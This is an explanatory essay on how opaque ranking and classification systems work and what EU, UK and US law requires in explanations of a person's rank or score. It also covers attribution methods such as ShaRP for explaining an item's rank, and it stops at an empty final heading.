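# Checking rankings made by opaque models, and what an explanation of a ranking or classification should contain

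## How rankings and classifications work, and who needs to check them

A ranker is any system that puts a set of items in order. Search engines rank web pages, recruitment software ranks applicants, and some hospitals use software that ranks scans waiting for a radiologist. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* include RentSense, a tool that gives council staff a prioritised list of tenants in arrears to contact. A classifier assigns each item to a class, such as urgent or not urgent. Ranking and classification overlap a good deal. For example, *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explaining rankings, treats picking the best k candidates as a special case of ranking them all.

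Many rankers are opaque models, which means that the person concerned can see the inputs and outputs but cannot tell why the model produced a given output. How opaque a model is depends on who is looking at it, since an engineer may be able to see all the weights when the applicant has only a rejection email.

Suppose a caseworker has 200 case files and time to read 40. Twenty of the files need urgent action, but nobody knows yet which twenty. The order of the files determines which 40 the caseworker reads. The caseworker is the reader of this list, and the people the files concern are the ranked people. Their own place on the list is at stake, and most of them will never see it.

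### Scores, pairs and whole lists

The simplest way to order the files is to give each one a score and sort by it, which engineers call pointwise ranking. Each file gets its score without reference to the other 199, so the work grows in proportion to the number of files, and a late arrival can be added without rescoring the rest. The drawback, according to *RLPO* (2026), a paper on ranking reviews, is that scoring items separately misses how they relate to each other, such as when several near the top are redundant. Here, five files about one household could fill the first five places.

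A pairwise ranker compares two files at a time and returns the more urgent one. For 200 files, one can compare all 19,900 pairs and count each file's wins and losses (Copeland's method), or use a sorting algorithm, which needs about 1,500 comparisons. Sorting assumes that the results are consistent. If file A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the final order depends on which pairs the algorithm compares.

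A whole-list ranker, called "listwise" in the literature, takes in all the files together and returns them in order. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) describes this as typically the most accurate approach, because the ranker processes every candidate at once, but notes that both accuracy and efficiency fall on large sets. Developers often work around this by ranking a long list one section, or "window", at a time.

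A whole-list ranker's output can also depend on the order of its input. *Ranked by Position* (2026) measured this on film recommendations by moving one film through every input position, holding the other candidates fixed, and recording its output rank. For films the test counted as irrelevant, the average output rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input position in one model, and by only 0.06 in a model built to ignore input order. A known remedy is to shuffle the input several times and merge the resulting rankings, which *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) credits to Tang and colleagues.

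An item's rank always depends on the other items in the ranking, but its score can depend on its own features alone. Pliatsika and colleagues show the difference with eight invented college applicants. Each applicant's score is 0.4 × grades + 0.4 × test + 0.2 × essay, and the top four get an interview.

| Applicant | Grades | Test | Essay | Score | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 1 |
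| Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 7 |
| Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 8 |

If Dia's essay mark rises from 4 to 5, her score rises to 4.6, but she stays third because this only ties her with Bob and Cal. Eli and Fay have the same score, and the tie-break gives Eli an interview but not Fay, so no breakdown of her score can explain why she missed out. If Bob withdraws, Fay moves into the top four even though nothing in her file has changed.

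The table also shows that a weight and an influence are different things. The essay has the lowest weight of the three marks, but sorting on the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order. The reason is easy to miss: grades and test add up to 9 for each of the first six applicants, so the essay is the only thing that separates them. Anyone who read the formula and concluded that essays hardly matter would have it backwards for this group. (This is also why methods for explaining a score do not carry over directly to explaining a place.)

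### Where the cut-off falls

A cut-off is the position or score below which items are rejected or never read, and it turns a ranking into a classification. It can be a fixed score or a fixed position. With a fixed score, a file's class depends on that file alone, but the number of files that pass changes from day to day. A fixed position, such as the caseworker's 40, keeps that number constant, but a file's class then depends on which other files came in. On a day with 60 urgent files, a cut-off at position 40 leaves out at least 20 of them, while a fixed score might pass all 60 to a caseworker who can read only 40.

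Hiring uses both ranking and classification. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that a high score or rank may get an applicant an interview, while a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before any recruiter has looked at the application.

A cut-off can also arise without anybody setting one. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* has a case study of a recruiting manager who sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score from software. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. This habit turns a red score into a rejection, and the regulator counts those rejections as solely automated decisions.

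It is unclear how common this is. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026, and the regulator says this was not an audit. The report finds that many employers who use such tools are likely making solely automated decisions, though most of those the ICO spoke to thought of the tools as decision support.

### A formula, a trained model, a language model

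Some rankers follow a published formula, and the one that orders US patients waiting for a donor lung is unusually well documented. The US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA)'s *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*, updated in May 2026, lists eight attributes. Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 100% on each attribute. The formula multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight and adds the results to give a score out of 100. The weights are 23.6 points each for expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one, 18.9 for being under 18 at registration, 15 for the distance between donor and transplant hospital, and 4.7 each for blood type, antibody sensitisation, height and having been a living donor.

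The urgency rating is (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24, where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the coming year without a transplant. Someone with 247 expected days gets 1.8 points; someone with 30 gets 17.9. The formula is designed to rise steeply for the most urgent patients. A patient's doctor can redo the calculation and find an error in it, but d comes from a statistical model of survival, so even a published formula can depend on a prediction. The score also changes with each donor because the distance to the donor changes, and the system draws up a new list every time.

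Before 2023, the system first classified patients into ordered groups, such as those with an identical blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, and then ranked them by medical score only within each group. A very sick patient just beyond that distance could rank below everyone within it.

Other rankers learn from past choices. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one on roughly 2 million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, the software searches each message for certain words and phrases, combines their weights into a probability that the message is urgent, and adds a red flag if the probability passes a threshold. It learned the weights from 53,635 earlier messages that staff had flagged as urgent and a random sample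 of about 5.4 million others.

In 2024, 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent (its precision), and it flagged 79.7% of all urgent messages (its recall). DWP regards the low precision as normal for a rare outcome. Staff still read the unflagged messages, so an urgent message without a flag is delayed rather than rejected.

The training data is more worrying. Staff had only flagged messages that contained particular key words, so some urgent messages without those words may have been labelled non-urgent. A model trained on these labels will tend to miss similar messages. If the 2024 recall figure was calculated from the same kind of flags, it would not count those misses.

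The third kind of ranker is a language model asked to score or sort. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers a fairly old and small one, BART, which processes about 25,000 scanned letters a day. The system turns each theme, such as financial hardship, into a statement and computes the probability that the letter implies it. Staff get a daily shortlist of people who may need help. During development, the team tuned the thresholds on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. Two real letters is a very small sample, but the team kept adjusting the thresholds after daily manual review of live output. The "appeals" entry is "N/A", as it is for the message-flagging tool. The reason given for the letter scanner is that its output does not affect anyone's benefit award.

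An operator can get a ranking from a newer model in three ways, depending on how the prompt is worded. The operator can ask whether a file is relevant and use the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score, as *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The operator can also ask which of two files is more relevant, or give the model all the files and ask it to rank them. According to *ListK* (2026), scores from models without task-specific training are often unreliable, and general-purpose models are poor at ranking whole lists because standard training does not prepare them for it. However, that paper proposes its own whole-list method, and claims about what general-purpose models cannot do tend to become outdated quickly.

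### Readers, ranked people and operators

The caseworker wants to know whether the 160 unread files, taken together, include anything important, and can't learn this from explanations of the files at the top. Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta (2022), in *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings*, warn of the same problem in hiring, where managers may check the ranker's accuracy among the top candidates and become falsely confident about the ones lower down.

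A ranked person asks why their own file is placed where it is, and whether that placement is right. The answer depends partly on their data and the ranking rule, and partly on other people's files, which they usually cannot see. Yuan and colleagues point out that universities can at least make educated guesses about which reported data will change their league table position, whereas a job applicant typically faces a ranker that is obscure and inaccessible.

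Operators, who run the ranker, have their own concerns. In November 2025 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation policy, raised the weight on distance in the lung score from 10% to 15%. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that organisations were increasingly offering organs outside the ranked order, and that shorter journeys should make the order easier to follow. All the other weights shrank to make room, so the points for being a child fell from 20 to 18.89. The change may well have been sensible, but the reasons for it concerned logistics and compliance, and a family whose child moved down a list as a result would have different questions.

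The three sets of concerns can also differ in the caseworker's office. A ranker that puts 18 of the 20 urgent files in the first 40 would please most operators, but the two people whose urgent files it ranked lower still have a justified complaint.

### Recall, position and the unsorted list

Recall at depth k is the share of all relevant items that appear among the first k. If 12 of the 20 urgent files are in the first 40, recall at depth 40 is 60%. Shuffling the files at random would put four urgent ones in the first 40 on average, a recall of 20%, and about 87% of shuffles would put between two and six there. Finding six on one occasion is therefore weak evidence that a ranker does better than chance.

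The caseworker can count the urgent files among the 40, but calculating recall also requires the number among the 160 that nobody opened. Somebody has to read at least a sample of those to estimate that number.

Recall at depth 40 also assumes that the reader gives the fortieth file the same care as the first. The position effect is the extra attention an item gets because of its place in the list, regardless of its merit. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) states the usual assumption that a user's chance of examining an item depends only on its rank, is greater nearer the top, and drops to zero beyond some position K. For the caseworker, K is 40, and how attention varies between ranks 1 and 40 is an empirical question.

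Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured how a post's position affects whether people select it on social media. They showed 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with ten posts and asked them to choose one to three to read further. They rotated the same ten posts to different starting points for different participants, so any post could appear at any rank while mostly keeping its neighbours. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices, and they did not rate the lower posts as worse. A caseworker with a duty to read 40 files may well behave differently from someone browsing Reddit, but the result is a reason not to rely on readers' own reports of how they used a list.

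Rotating the order separates the effect of position from the quality of the items. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that on a platform for short-term jobs, the chance of a user favouriting a listing fell by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. Nobody had randomised the order there, so better listings may have been placed higher, and the paper presents the figure as descriptive only. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) argues that a perfectly rational user would favour the top of the list because rank carries information about relevance. That argument depends on how good the ranker is, which a reader of an opaque ranking does not know.

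The natural comparison is with an unsorted list, one in an order the model did not choose. Several quite different orders go by that name:

- Random order carries no information about the files. That makes it the cleanest baseline, and also a measuring tool: *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes random ordering as a direct diagnostic for position bias, since any leftover preference for the top must come from the position itself.
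- Arrival order carries the length of the wait, which many people regard as a claim in its own right. Waiting time was the main basis for allocating donor lungs in the US before medical scores replaced it. It can also mislead. If staff have already pulled the obvious emergencies out of the older files, oldest-first could do worse than a shuffle.
- Date order depends on which date. Sorting by the date of a court hearing comes close to sorting by urgency, while sorting by when a clerk last edited the file probably does not.
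- Alphabetical order has little to do with urgency, but it is stable, and the same people come last every time.

Saying that a ranking is "better than unsorted" means little unless we know which unsorted list it was compared with. A ranker with 30% recall at depth 40 beats a random shuffle on average, but it might do worse than sorting by hearing date.

This leaves the caseworker and the 200 people in the files with three questions. What should an explanation of a person's place in the ranking contain, when that place depends partly on files the person cannot see? Does the ranker's order help the caseworker more than the order the files would otherwise have had? How can the caseworker or the people in the files check the ranking without seeing inside the model?

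## What laws and courts require an explanation to contain

Legislators and courts have partly answered the first of these questions. Some rules require a company to publish the criteria behind a ranking for everyone who might appear in it. Others require an organisation to explain one result to one person, usually after the event. Statutes and judgments are good evidence of what organisations must explain to the people they rank, but they don't show whether anyone understands the explanations or uses them to find errors.

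To compare the rules, suppose 200 people apply for a job in the EU. Software scores and ranks them, and the recruiter reads the first 40 applications and rejects the other 160 unread. The applicant in 40th place scored 71.4. The applicant in 41st place scored 71.2, and she has only a rejection email.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the most developed right to information about automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the decision-making for them, if they ask. Articles 13 and 14 use the same wording for what an organisation must provide without being asked when it obtains someone's data.

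The right mainly concerns decisions under Article 22, which are those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" excludes the many decisions that are only partly automated. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right is effective because of this exclusion.

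It was also unclear whether a company makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that another company acts on. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The case arose after a rejected borrower asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks, how it had calculated a score. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that the banks made the decisions and it merely supplied information.

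Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, divides the test into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or significant effects. Refusing credit was clearly the type of decision covered, and SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically. The dispute was over whether a score could itself be a decision. The Court relied on the German court's account that an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost every case. It also reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if the agency's scoring did not count as a decision, because a bank usually cannot explain a score it bought.

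The applicant in 41st place has a strong argument under this test. Nobody read her application, so her place settled the outcome at least as firmly as a SCHUFA score does, and it should not matter if an outside vendor supplied the ranking. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. However, SCHUFA concerned a score, so applying it to a position in a ranking is an inference. Her argument would also weaken if the recruiter had looked properly at all 200 applications, and she cannot know whether that happened.

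### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but it cited trade secrets and refused to say more. The score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

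An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had given CK nothing further. CK went to court again, and this second court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
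- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could have used this list to test whether the explanation was accurate.

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result, but it did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and the company must give one even if its system is complex.

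The Court said that for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different outcome. The Court treated this, known as a counterfactual explanation, as one acceptable way to explain a credit profile, but did not require it in every case.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the right as one to an account of how a person's data produced the result, sufficient for them to check and contest it. The Court's ruling clearly supports the ability to contest, since the Court said the right's main purpose is to let people state their view and challenge the decision. Its support for the ability to check is weaker. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to establish that it was true. The Court replied that she can verify her own data under a different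 part of Article 15, and that the company must explain the gap between the score it sent her and the assessment behind the refusal. It did not require enough detail for her to recalculate the result. The expert's list would have come closer to providing that detail, although most people would probably find it harder to read.

For the applicant in 41st place, an adequate explanation might read: "We scored your years of experience, your qualifications and your answers to four questions. With one more year of relevant experience, you would have scored 71.9 and we would have read your application." This would tell her a good deal, but not whether a smaller change would have been enough, or whether the person in 40th place deserved a score of 71.4. If a data error added half a point to that person's score, the applicant lost her place because of it, and an accurate explanation of her own score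 would not reveal this.

She would also have to take the employer's word that the explanation is true. The phrase "actually applied" legally requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the system did. CK discovered a problem only because her explanation contradicted the result. An invented but plausible explanation would have been much harder to spot.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

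The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing. Article 86, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems listed in Annex III, including ones for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

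The duty under Article 86 falls on the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will mainly matter when a person made the final decision after seeing the system's score. A recruiter who opened all 200 applications but relied heavily on the ranking might fall outside the GDPR right and still owe an explanation under Article 86.

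Going by the wording of *Article 113* of the AI Act, which sets the starting dates, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Article 113 now delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the Act's general date.

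It may not do much before the end of 2027, for three reasons:

- The provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until they apply, though the applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.
- Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act reaches operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. (Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply in any case.) Read literally, this could exempt an employer who keeps using an older ranker.
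- The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, in Article 26(11), falls within the postponed part. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists it among the rights that the Omnibus affects. Someone may therefore have a right to an explanation without anyone having to tell them that there is something to explain.

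If the right applies, the applicant would learn that software ranked her, that the recruiter read only the first 40 applications, and which considerations mattered most. Article 86 does not expressly entitle her to the weights, the data used or the change that would have moved her up the ranking. Courts might interpret "main elements" to include some of this, as the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's "logic involved" broadly.

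### Rules for published rankings

Other rules require companies to describe a ranking to everyone in advance. Article 5 of the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation requires services such as online marketplaces, hotel booking sites and app stores to state in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" that determine ranking, and the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters. Search engines must publish a similar description. If businesses can pay for a better position, the company must explain how this works and how it affects the ranking.

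These descriptions must be good enough for a business to understand whether, how and to what extent the ranking takes account of the characteristics of its goods or services, and how relevant those characteristics are to consumers. Under the European Commission's 2020 guidelines on ranking transparency, a list of parameters is not enough. A booking site that named only "price, reviews and location" would fall short, because a hotel owner could not tell how these affect the order. However, companies don't have to disclose their algorithms.

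The regulation does not cover the job applicant, because she is not a business selling to consumers through a platform. If she owned the hotel ranked 41st on a booking site, she might learn that guest reviews count for more than price, and that cancellations lower a hotel's rank. She would not learn her hotel's values on these measures, how they compare with those of the hotel ranked 40th, or whether the site had recorded them correctly.

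Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems to ordinary users in plain language. Under the DSA, these systems include software that orders search results or a feed. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change them. If several options are available, users must be able to switch between them easily. The people or businesses being ranked get the same general description as everyone else.

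The DSA requires individual reasons only when a platform restricts somebody's content or account for being illegal or breaking its rules. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets out what this "statement of reasons" under Article 17 must contain:

- the restriction, with its territorial scope and duration where relevant
- the facts and circumstances behind it
- whether the platform used automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
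- clear information about the options for redress

Demotion counts as a restriction, so a seller whose listing is moved from 5th to 41st place for breaking a rule on misleading photos should get all of this. The seller gets no individual statement of reasons if the ordinary ranking puts the same listing in 41st place, although the loss of customers may be identical. *Record Sufficiency* calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing record with prescribed content for an individual decision, but notes that empirical studies have found large differences in what platforms submit to the EU's public database of these statements.

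The Platform-to-Business Regulation is still in force but may soon be repealed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law, and the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the regulation's repeal as part of it. (The AI Omnibus, which has already become law, is separate.) Parliament and the Council were still negotiating on 7 October 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated tracker whose summaries may contain errors. According to the tracker, provisions that other laws refer to would stay until those laws change, or until the end of 2032 at the latest.

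If the EU repeals the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, its definitions of services such as search engines would need to stay in force because the Digital Markets Act relies on them (Göhsl, 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*). The duty to publish ranking criteria could still end. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act would remain, but it does not include the P2B Regulation's test of whether a business can understand how its own characteristics affect its ranking.

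### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender generally has 30 days to send this notice. It cannot merely cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

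The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to relate to factors it actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

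The commentary also suggests ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. It can also compare the applicant with the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as this invented example shows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
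| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of employment | 20 | 26 | 15 |
| Savings | 18 | 21 | 24 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls short most on length of employment, by 6 points. She is above the average for everyone on employment, but 6 points below it on savings. Both reasons are true and specific, but they would lead her to do different things before applying again.

Suppose a lender has money for 40 loans and an applicant ranks 41st. Telling her that she came 41st would probably fail for the same reason as telling her that she missed a qualifying score. The lender would instead have to name the factors that hurt her application most. She would not learn how much each factor hurt, what change would have been enough, or that she missed out by one place. That last fact might be the most useful if the lender expects to have more money next month.

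In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, stated in a circular on complex algorithms that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even when it uses a model it cannot easily interpret, and that the difficulty of doing so is no defence. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on the circular should check that it still stands. Withdrawal would not remove the duty the circular interpreted, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither has an exception for opaque models.

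The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the GDPR will be an important guide to what these explanations contain, because the two laws use similar language.

### The rules side by side

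| Rule | Who gets the explanation | Before or after | General criteria or personal reasons | Relative weight | Data used | What would change the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected, on request | After (Articles 13 and 14 add general information earlier) | Personal | Not expressly | Yes, which of the person's data | Can be sufficient, but not always required |
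| AI Act Article 86 | The person affected, on request | After | Personal | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Platform-to-Business Article 5 | Businesses on the platform; the public, for search engines | Before | General | Yes, in general terms | No individual data | Only as far as general criteria suggest it |
| DSA Article 27 | All users of the platform | Before | General | Yes, in general terms | No individual data | Options for changing the user's own feed |
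| DSA Article 17 | The person whose content the platform restricts | When the restriction begins | Personal | No | Facts relied on | Not expressly |
| Regulation B | The refused credit applicant | After | Personal | No, only the principal reasons | The factors that counted most | No |

None of these provisions expressly requires an organisation to disclose the applicant's position, the number of people ranked, or the score at the cut-off. The omission makes sense for a credit score with a fixed pass mark, but less so for a ranking with a fixed number of places. The applicant could probably obtain her own score and position through the GDPR's general right of access, since the Court of Justice treated CK's credit profile as personal data that CK could request. The cut-off score is harder to obtain because it is another person's score.

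### Gaming, trade secrets and other people's data

Companies that run rankings often object that people will exploit any criteria they disclose. If a job portal revealed that its ranker rewards the phrase "project management", applicants would soon add it even if they had no such experience. The ranking would then get worse for recruiters and honest applicants. The Platform-to-Business Regulation partly addresses this objection by letting companies withhold information that would, with reasonable certainty, enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

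The problem is more serious for some criteria than for others. An applicant who learns that the ranker counts a nursing qualification can benefit only by getting one or by lying, and employers can check qualifications. Adding a phrase to a CV is much easier. A supporter of disclosure might reply that if the phrase stops working as a criterion once people know about it, it was never a very good measure of merit, and that seems right. But the same argument doesn't seem to hold for every criterion, because fraud detection often depends on weak signals that fraudsters would remove if they knew about them.

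Telling applicants after a rejection why they were rejected reveals less about a model than publishing its weights, although someone who collected hundreds of these explanations could reconstruct much of the model. US lenders have given reasons for decades and still use credit scores. This suggests that scoring can remain useful when lenders disclose their reasons, but it doesn't show how much applicants game the scores.

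Companies object that their scoring methods are trade secrets, valuable because competitors do not know them. Austrian law generally excluded access to information when it would compromise a business or trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance with such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The result cannot be a refusal to provide any information.

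The conflict is also smaller than it first appears, because the Court does not consider a complex formula an adequate explanation. A company can therefore often give a good explanation while keeping its formula secret. Delay is the bigger problem in practice. CK's case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. More than five years passed between the first Austrian court's decision in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's ruling, and few rejected job applicants would persist that long.

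Protecting other people's data makes rankings harder to explain than credit scores. CK's expert wanted other people's scores to check the explanation, but the applicant in 41st place needs them to understand her result at all. The Court applied the same procedure to other people's data as to trade secrets, in which the authority or court sees the data and decides what to pass on. That authority or court could compare the 40th and 41st applications without showing the applicant anyone else's CV.

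More simply, the employer could give her the cut-off score without a name. With 200 applicants, "the last person we considered scored 71.4" reveals almost nothing about anybody. But if five colleagues are competing for one promotion, she will know whose score it is.

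## Methods that explain an ordering

The usual tool for explaining an opaque ranker is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The two best-known attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, explain a single number for a single item, such as a credit score. An employer who owes an explanation to the applicant in 41st place could use them to show how she came to score 71.2, but not why that score put her in 41st place rather than 10th. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain the order.

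### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose an employer scores three candidates, half on a test and half on an interview.

| Candidate | Test | Interview | Score | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 62 | 66 | 2 |
| C | 50 | 64 | 57 | 3 |

The test and interview have equal weights, but the test alone determines the order. Sorting by test mark gives A, B, C, the same order as sorting by score, while sorting by interview mark gives the reverse. The test marks span 40 points and the interview marks only 4, so the interview can't offset the gaps in test marks. If all three had scored 70 on the test, the same formula would have ranked them by interview mark alone. The essay marks in the college example from Pliatsika and colleagues had the same kind of hidden influence.

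Explaining the score can also highlight a feature that had no effect on the order. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, built a fictional hiring model that cuts a candidate's score by 90% if they don't meet the job requirements. They then ranked a group of candidates who all met the requirements. The requirements could not affect the order, but SHAP, applied to the individual scores, still identified them as important.

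### Dividing up a candidate's place

ShaRP, the software that Pliatsika and colleagues developed, makes the user choose what to explain. There are four options: an item's score, its rank, its presence in the top k, and its order relative to one other item. To explain a candidate's rank, ShaRP does the following:

1. It replaces some of the candidate's features with those of another candidate, the "donor".
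2. It puts the altered candidate back into the list, leaves everyone else unchanged, and records the new place.
3. It repeats this with each donor and averages the places.
4. It does the same for every combination of features, and calculates how much the average place improves when a given feature gets its true value back.

The Shapley value of feature i combines these improvements:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

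Here d is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average result when the candidate keeps her own values for the features in S and borrows the rest. The fraction gives every order of adding the features equal weight. Since a lower rank number is better, ShaRP reverses the sign for ranks, so a positive number means the feature helped.

With two features, this is easy to do by hand. In this example, candidate A has B and C as the background set, meaning the people who can act as donors. Tied candidates each get the average of their places.

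| A keeps her own | With B's other marks | With C's other marks | Average place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither mark | Score 66, ties with B: 1.5 | Score 57, ties with C: 2.5 | 2 |
| Test only | Score 76: 1 | Score 77: 1 | 1 |
| Interview only | Score 65: 2 | Score 55: 3 | 2.5 |
| Both marks | Score 75: 1 | Score 75: 1 | 1 |

If A gets her test mark back first, her average place improves from 2 to 1. If she gets it back after the interview mark, it improves from 2.5 to 1. The test's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 1.25 places. The interview mark worsens her average place by 0.5 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its value is −0.25. The two values add up to 1, which is the gap between the average place of 2 and A's actual place of 1.

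The tie rule and the background set both affect the result. If a tie always put the altered candidate below her rival, the test would get 1.5 and the interview 0. If B were the only donor and the original tie rule applied, the test would get 0.75. An explanation of this kind should state which candidates were compared and how the software handled ties.

The feature that contributes most to an item's score may not contribute most to its rank. Pliatsika and colleagues applied ShaRP to a ranking of 189 US computer science departments by their publications in four areas. Texas A&M University came 34th. Interdisciplinary work contributed most to its score, and theory lowered it. Systems research contributed most to its rank, at 20.8 places, followed by artificial intelligence (19.5), interdisciplinary work (18.7) and theory (2.0). The explanations differ partly because a few very strong departments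 pull up the average score. Over 70% of departments are below that average, so many of their features look like weaknesses in an explanation of the score.

ShaRP can also explain trained models, because it only has to run them on altered inputs. In one test on job applicants to a moving company, the features were sex, race and weight-lifting ability. In one of the two models, sex had little effect, but race raised many applicants by roughly 400 places in a list of 2,000. Race still mattered after the researchers retrained the model on data adjusted to reduce bias. Measuring the model's accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect of race.

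The main drawback is computing time, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Explaining one department's rank exactly took about 0.02 seconds, while explaining one person's rank among 3,546 people, with ten features, took 33 minutes. Sampling only 20 donors and reusing stored model outputs cut the time to about 9 seconds, and the contributions still added up to nearly the right rank. In a test with thirteen academics, those who saw explanations of rank answered 73% of questions correctly, against 67% for those who saw explanations of score. The group was too small to settle whether rank explanations help readers.

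### "Why is A above me?"

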